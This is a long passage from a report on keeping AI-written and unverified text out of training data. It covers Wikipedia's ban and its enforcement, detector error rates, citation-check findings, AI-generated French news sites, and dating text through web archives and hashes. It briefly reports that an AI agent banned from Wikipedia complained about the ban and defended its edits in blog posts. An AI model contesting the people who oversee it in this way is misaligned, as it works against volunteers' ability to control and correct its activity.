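G15 requires evidence of carelessness, such as a leftover "Here is your article about…", which anyone who had read the page before posting it would have removed. No detector score, however high, is a valid ground for speedy deletion, because detectors make mistakes and because even a perfect detector could show only that a model wrote the words, not whether an editor had checked them.

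G15 applies to one page at a time, but someone who pastes text from a chatbot has often done so on many pages. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in force by June 2026, lets volunteers undo a series of edits by such an editor without reviewing each one, and propose the editor's articles for deletion if nobody else contributed much to them. An administrator deletes a proposed article if nobody objects within five days and the case meets the requirements.

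To meet the requirements, the editor must have been blocked for AI use, become inactive, or admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. Otherwise, other editors must have agreed in a public discussion that removal is appropriate. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Volunteers have to work out when the editor began using AI, and edits made before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to qualify.

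Removals will delete some human writing along with the AI text, so any editor may restore a removed text by taking responsibility for it. The editor must closely review all the content and its sources and rework them where necessary, but the guideline does not require rewriting the text from scratch. AI-written sentences can therefore return to the encyclopedia once a person has checked them.

### How much AI text arrives

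In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of the share of new articles written by AI. They ran two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, on recently created pages. They set the thresholds so that the detectors flagged 1% of pages from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged about 5% of new English articles from August 2024. The researchers present their figures as lower bounds, but some of the flags must be mistakes. If the detectors caught every AI article, a flag rate of 5% would mean a true share of about 4%, and each AI article they missed would raise that number.

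Lebleu later worked with Pangram, a company whose detector Wiki Education also uses. According to Le Fil IA, the detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from 2024, because they come from a different detector and include drafts, many of which never become articles. They also cover only new pages, while most of Wikipedia's text is older than ChatGPT.

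The reason for the fall from 20% is unknown. The new rules may have discouraged people, or newer models may produce text that Pangram does not yet detect. If "early 2026" means the weeks before 20 March, the general ban cannot be the cause, though the November guideline could be.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports a similar fall in the organisation's courses. The share of student-added content that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025, then dropped to just above 10% after staff began giving guidance and sending automatic emails about flagged text. Here too, students may have changed their habits or Pangram may be missing more AI text, and the organisation has no good way of measuring how much it misses.

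The evidence on false alarms is better. Wiki Education ran years of old student work through Pangram before adopting it, and Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports "zero hits from before late 2022". This is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the false positive rate is zero. In a test of 1,000 old texts, for example, a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of human writing would have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Old work also can't show how often the detector wrongly flags the writing of people today, some of whom have picked up phrases from chatbots.

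### Detectors on real editing tasks

Many tests of detectors use text that a model wrote from a simple instruction, such as a request for an article on a given subject. Wikipedia editors often use models for narrower tasks. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) built *WETBench* to test detectors on three of these: writing a paragraph, summarising a text and changing its style. They chose the tasks based on editors' reports of how they use AI. They tried several instructions for each task, then used the best one to generate text in three languages with several models.

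Detectors trained on labelled examples of human and AI text were right 78% of the time on average. "Zero-shot" detectors, which have no such training and judge mainly by how predictable the wording is to a language model, averaged 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*TSM-Bench* (2026) extends this work and finds accuracy 10% to 40% lower on such tasks than in earlier benchmarks, probably because a model has less freedom when it summarises a given passage than when it invents an article, so its output stays closer to human writing. Training on editing tasks also helped detectors with generic AI text, but training on generic text did not help them with editing tasks. A detector's score on whole articles is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect a single paragraph rewritten with AI, which the March rule also forbids.

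### What one flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags, because human-written articles outnumber AI articles. If p is the share of AI text, s the share of AI text that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 new articles. The first case uses the Pangram estimate for early 2026 and a good detector, and the second has less AI text and a weaker detector. The detector figures are illustrative.

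| | 15% AI text, 95% caught, 1% false positives | 5% AI text, 80% caught, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles flagged | 1,425 | 400 |
| Human articles flagged | 85 | 475 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 46% |
| AI articles that pass | 75 | 100 |
| Human articles that pass | 8,415 | 9,025 |
| AI share of what passes | 0.9% | 1.1% |

An administrator who deleted every flagged article would be wrong in one of every 18 deletions in the first case and in more than half in the second. The two outcomes are similar for a developer, because about 99% of the text that passes is human-written in both, though the weaker detector discards 5% of the human-written articles instead of 1%. A developer can do without those articles, but if an administrator deleted them, 475 authors would have their own work removed as AI-written. A detector that is good enough for filtering a training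 corpus may therefore be much too unreliable for judging editors.

The result would be even worse with the accuracy found in *WETBench*. If a detector correctly identifies 78% of AI texts and 78% of human texts, and 15% of the texts are AI-written, only 38% of the texts it flags are AI-written.

The same arithmetic applies to people. The AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of chatbots recognised AI articles with about 90% accuracy, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That holds if half the pages the expert checks are AI-written. If the expert checked randomly chosen new articles, 15% of them AI-written, about four of the ten tags would be wrong. Volunteers mostly check pages that already seem suspicious, so one in ten may be roughly right for them, but it is too low for someone who works through all new pages in order.

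A flag can also correctly identify AI text but point to the wrong editor. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame and uses Wikipedia assignments, told a Wiki Education panel that some flags on her students' work were triggered by AI text already in the articles they were editing. The March guideline therefore requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions, and directs attention to the editor's recent edits and whether the text meets the content policies.

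### Whether the ban certifies anything

Most edits to English Wikipedia appear immediately, and nobody vouches for the authorship of any of them. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), which reports on Lebleu's interview, describes the ban's aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". At the last estimate, the detector flagged about one in six or seven new articles and drafts, and Lebleu considers it too early to measure the ban's effect.

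The ban does help developers. It probably deters people who would otherwise have used a chatbot. It also leads volunteers to remove AI text, so an article from last year that has been cleaned up is a safer choice than one from yesterday. Each presumptive removal should have an edit comment that links to the guideline and to the discussion of the editor. A developer could collect these comments and drop the same text from older copies of Wikipedia.

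Some editors object to the ban's approach and want to judge text by its quality, whatever its origin. The guideline's justification for the ban is that AI text often violates the content policies, so these editors might argue that Wikipedia could enforce those policies and allow AI text that meets them. Wiki Education comes close to this in practice. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff take it down and ask the student to quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. If the student can, staff consider the text acceptable.

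Enforcement can also harm individual editors. In a discussion on a forum for online community managers, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience criticises the English and German rules as "extreme AI-purity policies". The editor reports a false accusation over an article that was mostly the editor's own work, and two formal complaints that had no result. This is one side of one dispute, but the base-rate calculation suggests that there will be other false accusations. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes blog posts in which the agent complained about its ban and defended the quality of its edits, insisting that they "cited verifiable sources".

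The best practical reply is that a chatbot produces a page in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to compare it with its sources. Before the March vote, editors suspected that TomWikiAssist, an account that had written several articles, was a bot. Lebleu told Adair that such an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". A rule about origin lets volunteers refuse AI text without first checking every sentence. This shortcut works if AI text usually fails the check, and there is some evidence that it does. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the Wiki Education panel that every flagged text from his courses contained something that failed verification. He didn't say how often unflagged student work fails the same test, and a determined reader could probably find a loose citation in much of that too.

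For other editors, it matters in itself that humans write the text. Barkeep49, an influential editor who supported the March rule, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". Making chatbots more accurate would not address that concern, and it would not reassure a developer who wants human-written text to avoid model collapse.

In practice, enforcement has shifted somewhat towards whether a person has checked the text. G15 applies to unreviewed text, restored text must have been checked by a person, and Wiki Education's students can keep flagged text if they prove each claim. AI text that survives a dispute on English Wikipedia is therefore quite likely to be human-verified, though not human-written. Nothing in the article marks it as human-verified, and its editor has little reason to add a mark, because an editor who writes "drafted with Claude,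 checked against the county history" in the edit comment gives developers the information they want but also admits to breaking the rule.

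## Checking whether cited sources support the text

Wikipedia's edit history and its ban on AI text don't show whether anyone has opened an article's cited sources. A developer who wants human-verified text therefore needs to know how often those sources support the article's claims, and what a check can miss.

### The verifiability rule and what one check involves

Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires everything in an article to be attributable to a published, reliable source. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) explains that the article must cite such a source for any claim that someone has contested or is likely to contest. An article can therefore follow the rule and still contain many sentences without footnotes. Editors can mark a missing footnote with "citation needed", and more than 604,000 pages had at least one of these notices in June 2025. A wrong footnote is harder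 to notice, because someone has to open the source to find the error.

The corrected chatbot sentence in the invented entry on Arlow Bridge is "Opened in 1874, Arlow Bridge took the place of an earlier ferry and remained in use until 1931." If its only footnote cites the county history, an editor who checks it has to get hold of the book, find the page and look for the opening year, the ferry and the closing year. If the book gives both years but doesn't mention a ferry, the footnote supports only part of the sentence, and the editor has to find another source for the ferry or remove the mention of it.

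The editor should also judge the book itself. A self-published history may not count as reliable, and a recent one may have copied its facts from an earlier version of the Wikipedia article. The article and the book would then have no support except each other, a problem known as circular sourcing.

### Wiki Education's review of flagged articles

Wiki Education, whose programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, ran the largest check of this kind on suspected AI text. Pangram had flagged 178 of 3,078 articles created since 2022, and about half of the organisation's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

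Invented references, one of the grounds for speedy deletion, were relatively rare. But more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, at least 119, failed verification. They contained a plausible sentence with a footnote to a real and relevant source that did not include the information. Such a sentence may still be true, but a reader can't tell from the footnote.

Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, told the organisation's panel in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks ...". One likely reason is that a chatbot often writes from what it learned in training and adds references afterwards, choosing sources that are on the right topic but may not contain the fact.

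Most of the edits that staff reverted had looked acceptable on a quick read. A reviewer who marks a German article as sighted, or accepts a pending change on English Wikipedia, gives it only a quick read. According to a summary of the review by Wiki Education, staff moved some articles back to sandboxes (practice pages outside the encyclopedia), cut others to a few lines because most of the text was unverifiable, and recommended some for deletion.

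The review does not show that AI text fails more often than human text. In an online discussion of Wiki Education's findings, one commenter objected that footnotes that don't support the text have always been a widespread problem on Wikipedia, and that the staff had examined only flagged articles. The objection is a good one, especially because the two-thirds failure rate is for articles, not footnotes. If a careful human writer gets 97% of footnotes right, and one bad footnote is enough for an article to fail, an article with 30 footnotes has a 0.97³⁰, or 40%, chance of passing. About 60% of such articles would fail, which is not far below the rate for the flagged ones.

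The damage in the flagged articles was probably worse than that, because an article with one bad footnote in 30 does not need cutting to a few lines. For a proper comparison, staff would still need to check a random sample of human-written articles just as strictly. The organisation could use its student work from before ChatGPT, none of which Pangram flagged.

### The sites that Next identified

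A footnote can match its source and still be worthless, because a language model may have invented the source's content. In November 2026 Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, and Next, a French news site, announced a joint effort against such sources. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research information service, reports that Wikipedia has found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 French-language news sites that Next considers largely AI-generated.

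That is about 14 references for each cited site. If all of them are in the French edition, which has around 2.7 million articles, they affect at most about 1% of its articles. Most of these footnotes probably look like ordinary press references to a reader, though.

The work behind the list began in early 2024, when Google Alerts started sending Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at Next, links to unfamiliar news sites. The Media Online reports that the journalists named on them did not exist, and that the articles were translations or AI paraphrases of other outlets' work. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, lists the typical signs: authors who appear on no other site and have no LinkedIn page, and pictures with no credited photographer or agency. Truong (2026), in *IA et faux médias*, a joint article by the two partners, says that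 Next's staff judge the sites by eye. Next also has a free browser extension that warns readers when they open a listed site, and its users have sent in more than 5,000 further reports of suspected sites.

*« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, from the French media-criticism association Acrimed, quotes Next's definition of AI-generated news sites, which covers both authorship and checking. Next counts sites whose articles are largely AI-generated and have not been properly reread, verified or approved by anyone before publication. It excludes sites where journalists use AI for headlines, summaries, translations or research, and even sites where some writers "cheat" with it.

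The first half of that definition is easier to establish than the second, because outsiders rarely see what happens before publication. But one local news site states in its legal notice that a program writes its articles and that they appear without human review. Another site published up to 6,000 plagiarised articles a day, too many for any normal newsroom to read. For most sites, the lack of checking is an inference, so Truong describes their content as "probably" unreviewed.

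### How reliable the list is

In 2025 Next gave Wikipedia's volunteers an earlier list of just over 800 AI-generated sites that Wikipedia cited. The volunteers checked whether the sites could stay as sources, and the partners report no false positives. If these checks were independent and thorough, the true error rate is probably below 0.4%, which would mean no more than about eight mistakes among the 2,187 sites.

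That may be too optimistic. The volunteers may have looked for the same signs as Next and so repeated its mistakes. The list has also grown from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000, an average of almost 30 a day, which leaves little time for each one, though Next may be able to add many at once when it recognises a publisher that owns several. The wording has varied too. In December 2025, *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) described the 8,900 sites then on the list as "wholly or partly" AI-generated, which is looser than "largely".

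A larger source of error is that the list classifies whole sites, while a footnote points to one article. A program can compare the web address in each footnote with the list, but the address doesn't show who wrote the article. Waugh reports that some of the sites used to employ journalists and later replaced them with AI. A footnote from 2016 may therefore lead to a reporter's work on a site that now belongs on the list. Volunteers can avoid deleting such a footnote by mistake if they check in the edit history when it was added.

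A list of suspect sites can also miss AI-generated articles. The French newspaper group Ouest-France hosted an AI-generated news site, and the newspaper's environment section carried some of the site's articles as if the newspaper's own journalists had written them, according to Acrimed. A list would miss those articles unless it included the newspaper as well as the site.

Outsiders can't easily test or use the list, because Manach keeps the full version secret. The sites' owners often move to a new web address once someone exposes them, and secrecy makes them easier to follow. A developer who wanted to remove these sites from a crawl would need an agreement with Next and would have to update the list constantly.

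### Cleaning up the references

Wikimédia France and Next want to remove existing references to AI-generated sites and block new ones. During December 2026, volunteers are working through 31 of these sites, one a day. At that rate, all 2,187 would take six years, so the effect will depend on whether the volunteers start with the most cited sites and how well the blocking works.

If a volunteer deletes a footnote but leaves the sentence, the false claim stays in the article, and a developer using the current version can't see the only clue to its origin. The volunteer also has to find a better source or delete the claim. This is much slower than removing links, but a program that stripped out every link to a listed site would do more harm than good.

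### How an invented claim can return as a source

The following example shows how a false claim could enter the entry on Arlow Bridge without anyone breaking Wikipedia's ban on AI text.

1. An AI news site publishes an article on old bridges. The model adds that Arlow Bridge closed in 1931 because of a flood, which never happened.
2. An editor searches for sources on the bridge, finds the article and believes it. The editor writes "It closed in 1931 after a flood" and cites the site.
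3. A second editor opens the link, sees that the source mentions the flood and leaves the sentence alone.
4. A developer adds the Wikipedia article to a training corpus, perhaps several times over because Wikipedia counts as a high-quality source.
5. The resulting model repeats the flood to its users, and another AI news site publishes it. An editor looking for a second source now finds one.

The second step requires no more than ordinary carelessness. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), published by GESTE, a trade association of French online publishers, reports that AI-generated news sites reached 23 million people in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population. More than 60% of their traffic came from Google, where many editors also look for sources.

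Waugh describes how human journalists repeated a false story from AI-generated sites that cars more than ten years old would soon need a yearly inspection. An editor who cites one of those journalists has a human-written source from an outlet that may not be on any list. The last step also has some support, since Manach observes that more and more AI-generated content derives from other AI-generated content. Tracing one false claim through a model would be much harder, because the model keeps no record of which page a fact came from.

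The loop can also run faster. Ross told the Wiki Education panel that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles attractive to people who want to promote something. A chatbot that looks up the current article can repeat the flood the same day, long before any developer trains a new model on it.

A seal of human authorship on the Arlow Bridge article would be accurate, because a person wrote the sentence about the flood, and a perfect detector would classify it as human-written. A mark for human-verified text would also be accurate in the narrow sense, because the second editor compared the sentence with its source and found that they matched. Neither the marks nor the detector would keep the claim about the flood out of a training corpus.

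The footnote would be more useful than any of them because it names the site that invented the flood. A developer with Next's list could drop the sentence or give it less weight. But the developer would need a copy of Wikipedia with its footnotes, which plain-text copies like the one in the Olmo corpus usually leave out.

### Having AI check the citations

Perhaps AI can check the footnotes that people can't. Wikipedia already uses bots to look for missing references, dead links and sources that the community has banned, as El Louadi describes. These bots are fast, but they only check whether a source exists and where it comes from, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The same is true of the reference risk score that Wikimedia Enterprise sells.

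According to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, the foundation's AI strategy gives priority to tools for moderators and for patrollers, the volunteers who review recent edits. A language model could compare a sentence with the source it cites. This is easier than citing sources from memory, which chatbots fail at when they write articles, because the model is given the source.

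Older results are a poor guide to how well this would work. El Louadi cites a 2025 test in which eight AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, but models have improved greatly since then. The Frankfurt newspaper's investigation of German Wikipedia, where people checked what an AI had flagged, is a better precedent.

An imperfect tool could save volunteers a lot of work in such a role. Suppose 100 of 1,000 footnotes don't support their sentences, and a model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the good ones. Volunteers would have to read 135 sources instead of 1,000, and only 10 of the 865 footnotes that passed would be bad, about 1.2%. However, a third of the flags would be wrong, so a bot that deleted every flagged sentence would remove a lot of sound text.

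What the model can find depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Arlow Bridge example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The footnote cites a county history with an invented title | A catalogue search, by software or a person |
| The source doesn't contain the claim | The county history never mentions a ferry | A model or person with access to the book |
| An AI site invented the claim | The site's article describes the flood | A list such as Next's, or a search for an independent source |
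| A newspaper copied the claim from an AI site | A reporter repeats the flood | Finding out where the reporter got it |

A model that only compares sentences with their sources would find the second fault but not the last two. It may also have learned about the flood from Wikipedia during training, and so not flag it as doubtful.

Limited access to sources makes this problem worse. Oliver Wunsch, the art historian on the Wiki Education panel, noted that chatbots use free online sources more than authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. An automated checker is similarly limited to sources it can open. It could confirm in seconds that the AI news site reports the flood, but if the county history exists only in print, someone would have to go to a library to find out that the book doesn't mention a flood.

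## Web archives and dated copies from before ChatGPT

If the county history on Arlow Bridge came out in 1950, no chatbot can have written it. A web page has the same advantage if someone can show that its text existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This is the simplest provenance signal, because a developer doesn't have to judge the text's style or trust the author's account of how it was written. But the date is only indirect evidence that a human wrote the text, and it isn't evidence that the text is accurate.

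### The comparison with old steel

People often compare text from before ChatGPT to steel from before the first nuclear explosions. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, and from 1945 the air carried radioactive particles from the bombs. New steel became "a little bit radioactive", in the words of Chemistry World's *Low-background steel*, and was unsuitable for some instruments that measure faint radiation. According to Lab News' *Lab Babble*, scientists turned to older steel, notably from sunken ships.

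Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, applied the comparison to training data in a post on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. Rajiv Pant, a former chief technology officer of The New York Times, mentions the post in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025), but associates the idea mainly with John Graham-Cumming, a board member of the internet company Cloudflare. Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of older material, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022.

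Clean text is harder to supply than clean steel. Lab News points out that scientists need little old steel, that one battleship contains a lot of it, and that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal. AI developers want trillions of words, and the share of AI text on the web is still rising. Physicists can also test steel with a Geiger counter, while developers have to rely on records to date a text.

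### Machine-written text from before 2022

Programs wrote plenty of text before ChatGPT. Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and many sites published the results unedited to attract visitors from search engines. Spammers used software that copied articles and replaced some words with synonyms. The Associated Press has used a program to write company earnings reports since 2014.

Wikipedia has such text too. In 2002 a bot created about 30,000 English articles on American towns from census data. Another bot, Lsjbot, later wrote millions of articles in Swedish, Cebuano and Waray, including the great majority of those in the Cebuano edition. A Cebuano model trained on a 2022 copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release would therefore still be trained mostly on bot-written articles.

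Most of this text is easier to recognise than a chatbot's. Lsjbot worked under its own account, so the edit history shows which articles it wrote. Filters for repetitive text catch much of the old spam. Text from the first large language models is more of a problem. OpenAI began giving companies access to GPT-3 in 2020, and some of them sold marketing copy written with it well before ChatGPT. A cautious developer could move the cut-off back to the start of 2020, but would lose almost three more years of human writing.

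### Records that show a text's age

The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, goes back to 1996. Its crawlers record when they save each copy, and that time becomes part of the copy's web address. The digits 20150612081530, for example, stand for 12 June 2015 at 08:15:30. *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026) illustrates how much text can depend on these captures. Salon, an American online magazine, announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing, and it is unclear how long its site will stay up. It had published for 27 years before ChatGPT appeared, and the captures can show which of its articles date from those years.

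Anyone who relies on a capture has to trust the Internet Archive's clock and staff. The site's owner can also recognise the crawler and send it a different page from the one readers see. A page can even contain a script that fetches text from the owner's server whenever someone opens the saved copy, so a capture from 2021 can display words from 2026. A developer can avoid this last problem by taking the text from the saved file rather than from what a browser displays.

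Michael Nelson and David Rosenthal disagreed about how far to trust web archives (DSHR's Blog, 2020). Nelson, a computer scientist, had warned in a talk that people could use them to "insert bespoke fakes into our collective memory". Rosenthal, who writes the blog, thought the warning needed only one sentence: "Nothing that you see on the Web can be taken at face value." Both agree that an archived copy needs support from another source.

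Common Crawl's records offer some of that support. Each one contains the page's address, the time of capture and a hash of the content. The last snapshot completed before ChatGPT's release is from September and October 2022. Many companies and universities have kept copies of Common Crawl's snapshots, so a forger would have to alter all of them. The same is true of the dated copies of Wikipedia, known as dumps. Anyone who has a dump from October 2022, such as a library, can also use it to check whether Wikipedia's edit history still shows the same text for that date.

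With all these records, a developer has to match the text as well as the address, because an owner can put new text at an old address, as happened with some of the news sites on Next's list. The Olmo team kept only the newest of several near-identical copies. It could have preserved the evidence of age with little extra work by first recording the earliest capture with the same wording.

### Hashing a page and checking it later

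A developer can use a hash to check that a text is unchanged without trusting whoever stored it. Suppose a web page contains only the typing exercise "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and an archivist wants to record this on 1 October 2022.

1. The archivist runs the text through SHA-256, a public formula that turns a file of any length into 64 characters. For this sentence, they begin with d7a8fbb3.
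2. The archivist publishes all 64 characters somewhere that nobody can quietly change, such as a printed newspaper. A company called Surety began doing this in the classified advertisements of The New York Times in 1995.
3. In 2026 a developer receives what is supposed to be the same text and runs it through SHA-256. If the result matches the newspaper, the text is exactly what the archivist had.
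4. If someone has added a full stop to the sentence, the result begins with ef537f25 and the check fails.

Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different text with the same hash, so the developer mainly has to trust the newspaper's date. The developer has to check a web page's original file before extracting the readable text, because extraction changes the file and therefore its hash.

A trusted timestamp replaces the newspaper with a time-stamping authority, usually a company that specialises in digital signatures. The archivist sends it the hash, and the authority adds the time, signs both and sends them back. It never sees the text. The developer has to trust the authority to keep accurate time and protect its signing key, because anyone who stole the key could sign any date.

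One published hash can cover a whole archive. The archivist hashes every page, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. For a million pages, this takes 20 rounds. Proving later that a particular page was in the archive requires only that page and 20 other hashes.

A hash published today shows only that a text existed by today, even if the author wrote it in 2015. Archives could still benefit from hashing their old captures now, because a fake "capture from 2019" added next year would then be detectable.

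| Method | Whom the user has to trust | Use for text from before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine capture | The Internet Archive, and the site's owner at the time | Good, if the crawler saved the page |
| Common Crawl record | Common Crawl, or anyone with an old copy of the snapshot, and the site's owner | Good, but many pages are missing |
| Wikipedia dump | Wikimedia, or anyone who kept the dump | Good for Wikipedia only |
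| Published hash | The newspaper or other place of publication | Only if someone published it then |
| Trusted timestamp | The authority's clock and its care of the key | Only if someone requested it then |

### The Archive.today affair

In February 2026 English Wikipedia's editors had to decide what to do about Archive.today, a web archive whose operator appeared to have altered saved pages. The operator, who is anonymous, has run the site since 2012, and it saves pages when users request them. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 links to the archive on about 400,000 Wikipedia pages.

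The dispute began with a 2023 post by the blogger Jani Patokallio about who might be behind Archive.today. In January 2026 visitors noticed a script on the page where the site checks that they are human. It made their browsers send requests to Patokallio's blog, in an apparent attempt to overload it. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes what followed on Wikipedia. Editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February, and the main argument for keeping links to the site was that many sources survived only there. On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had altered saved pages. Two days later the discussion, which drew more than 200 editors, ended with a decision to remove the links and eventually block new ones.

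According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* (2026), Archive Today replaced the name "Nora" with Patokallio's in saved copies of another person's blog post, which made Patokallio appear to have written some comments there. Nora was an alias of the site's operator. The site later restored the original text, which could have destroyed the evidence, but people had saved the altered pages elsewhere. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, links to two of these copies in another archive, Megalodon, with capture dates of 19 and 20 February.

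In the comments below Mitchsavl's report, one editor objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances. The objection has some merit for a developer, because Archive.today had saved about 500 million pages by 2021, and a few changed names would make no difference to a language model. But Wikipedia cites individual pages, often on disputed matters, and a reader who follows a footnote can't tell whether the operator has altered that page. The risk for a developer is that the operator could change the text of a capture without changing its date. Nobody has found AI text that entered the archive this way. Hashes published at the time of capture would have exposed any such change.

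Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that 15% of the links affected by the decision, or about 104,000, are irreplaceable. French Wikipedia followed the English edition, but an administrator declined to block the site on all Wikimedia projects because one edition's decision was not enough. heise online reports that editors are to switch to other archives, such as the Internet Archive, where the original page is gone. Wikipedia will therefore depend more on the Internet Archive at a time when many publishers are blocking that archive.

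### Publishers that restrict the Internet Archive

Reddit began restricting the Internet Archive in August 2025. Late that year, The New York Times imposed what Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. A Times spokesperson, quoted in MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*, objected that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access to Times content". The Atlantic has blocked it for similar reasons.

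The Guardian has chosen a milder restriction. It still admits the crawler but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and the Internet Archive's API, which other programs use to fetch data, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* reports that Robert Hahn of The Guardian considers the API the obvious target for AI companies and the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data is less well structured.

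In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted news sites whose robots.txt files refuse at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. They found 241 in January 2026 and 382 in May, of which 342 were local. Five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers in the United States own many of these sites. Part of the increase may be because the second count included more crawler names and some sites from outside the original database. Some refusals may also have no effect. Graham says that the Wayback Machine doesn't use one of the crawlers on the list, nor does it use "ia_archiverbot", which 23 major news sites block, according to an analysis cited by WIRED. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that the list of sites includes European media but none from Germany.

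No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" and points to the limits and monitoring the archive uses against mass copying. "Unfounded" is too strong, because a 2023 Washington Post analysis, mentioned by The Next Web, found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. The archive allows only scholarship and research under its terms, but a company that ignores robots.txt may ignore its terms too.

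The blocks do limited damage to the record of old text, because a new capture can't give a page a date before December 2022 and many existing captures remain available. The Guardian's method can do more damage because it can hide old captures from people checking a date.

Blocks on the Internet Archive's crawler will affect the record of new text more than that of older text. The record had large gaps even before the blocks. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later, and estimates that the Wayback Machine has preserved only about 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's study. The new gaps are mostly in professional journalism. AI-generated news sites have little reason to block the crawler, so the dated record of 2026 may contain too much of their output and too few articles by reporters.

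### How old text loses value

A corpus that ends before 30 November 2022 contains nothing about ChatGPT or any later election, court ruling or medicine. If 2% of the statements in a reference work go out of date each year, about 8% will be wrong after four years and a third after twenty. The real rate depends on the subject. The entry on Arlow Bridge, which closed in 1931, will hardly change, while an entry on a telephone company may need correcting within months. A developer could therefore rely on old text for history and literature, and for other subjects look for newer text with other evidence of human checking.

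The stock of old text is also fixed. Developers can still collect more of it by scanning books. They can also repeat text in training, as the Olmo team did with its best web pages, but each repetition probably teaches a model less than the one before.

Old text stays useful longer as a standard of comparison than as a source of facts. Wiki Education and Brooks and colleagues both used writing from before ChatGPT to test how often detectors wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated. Such tests will become less reliable as people's writing changes, but probably more slowly than facts go out of date.

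### What an archive could record about text written today

An archive can state that a certain address delivered certain words at a certain time. Like Wikipedia's server, it can't see whether a person typed those words or pasted them from a chatbot. It could, however, record more of what it does see:

- any byline, AI label or signed content credential on the page;
- which sentences are new since the previous capture;
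- how many articles the site published that day;
- a hash of the page, with a timestamp from an outside authority.

A publisher that claims "our reporters write every article" could not later deny making the claim. The number of articles it publishes is evidence of whether anyone could have checked them.

The date of a capture also remains useful, because it rules out later models as the text's source. Text saved in December 2026 can't have got a false claim from a model released in 2028. Dates can also help with circular sourcing. If the archive saved the AI news site's story about the flood at Arlow Bridge three weeks before the flood appeared in the Wikipedia article, the site can't have copied it from there. A capture made after the Wikipedia edit would prove less, because it gives only the latest possible date for the story, which may have been online for months before the crawler arrived.

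Publishers could get this benefit without giving their articles to the Internet Archive. A newspaper could send the Archive only a hash of each article on the day of publication. The hash would reveal nothing useful to an AI company, but a developer who later paid for the articles could check that the newspaper had not rewritten them since.

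## Content credentials in plain text and Unicode's objection

A newspaper that deposits hashes of its articles can later prove that it hasn't rewritten them, but a developer has to know that the hashes exist and where to find them. A content credential combines the hash with a signed statement about the text's origin, usually with a date, in one record that can travel with the article. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC, designed the format mainly for picture, video and sound files, which have room for hidden data. Plain text has no such room, and C2PA's solution led to a dispute in 2026 with the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that assigns a number to each character.

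### What a credential contains

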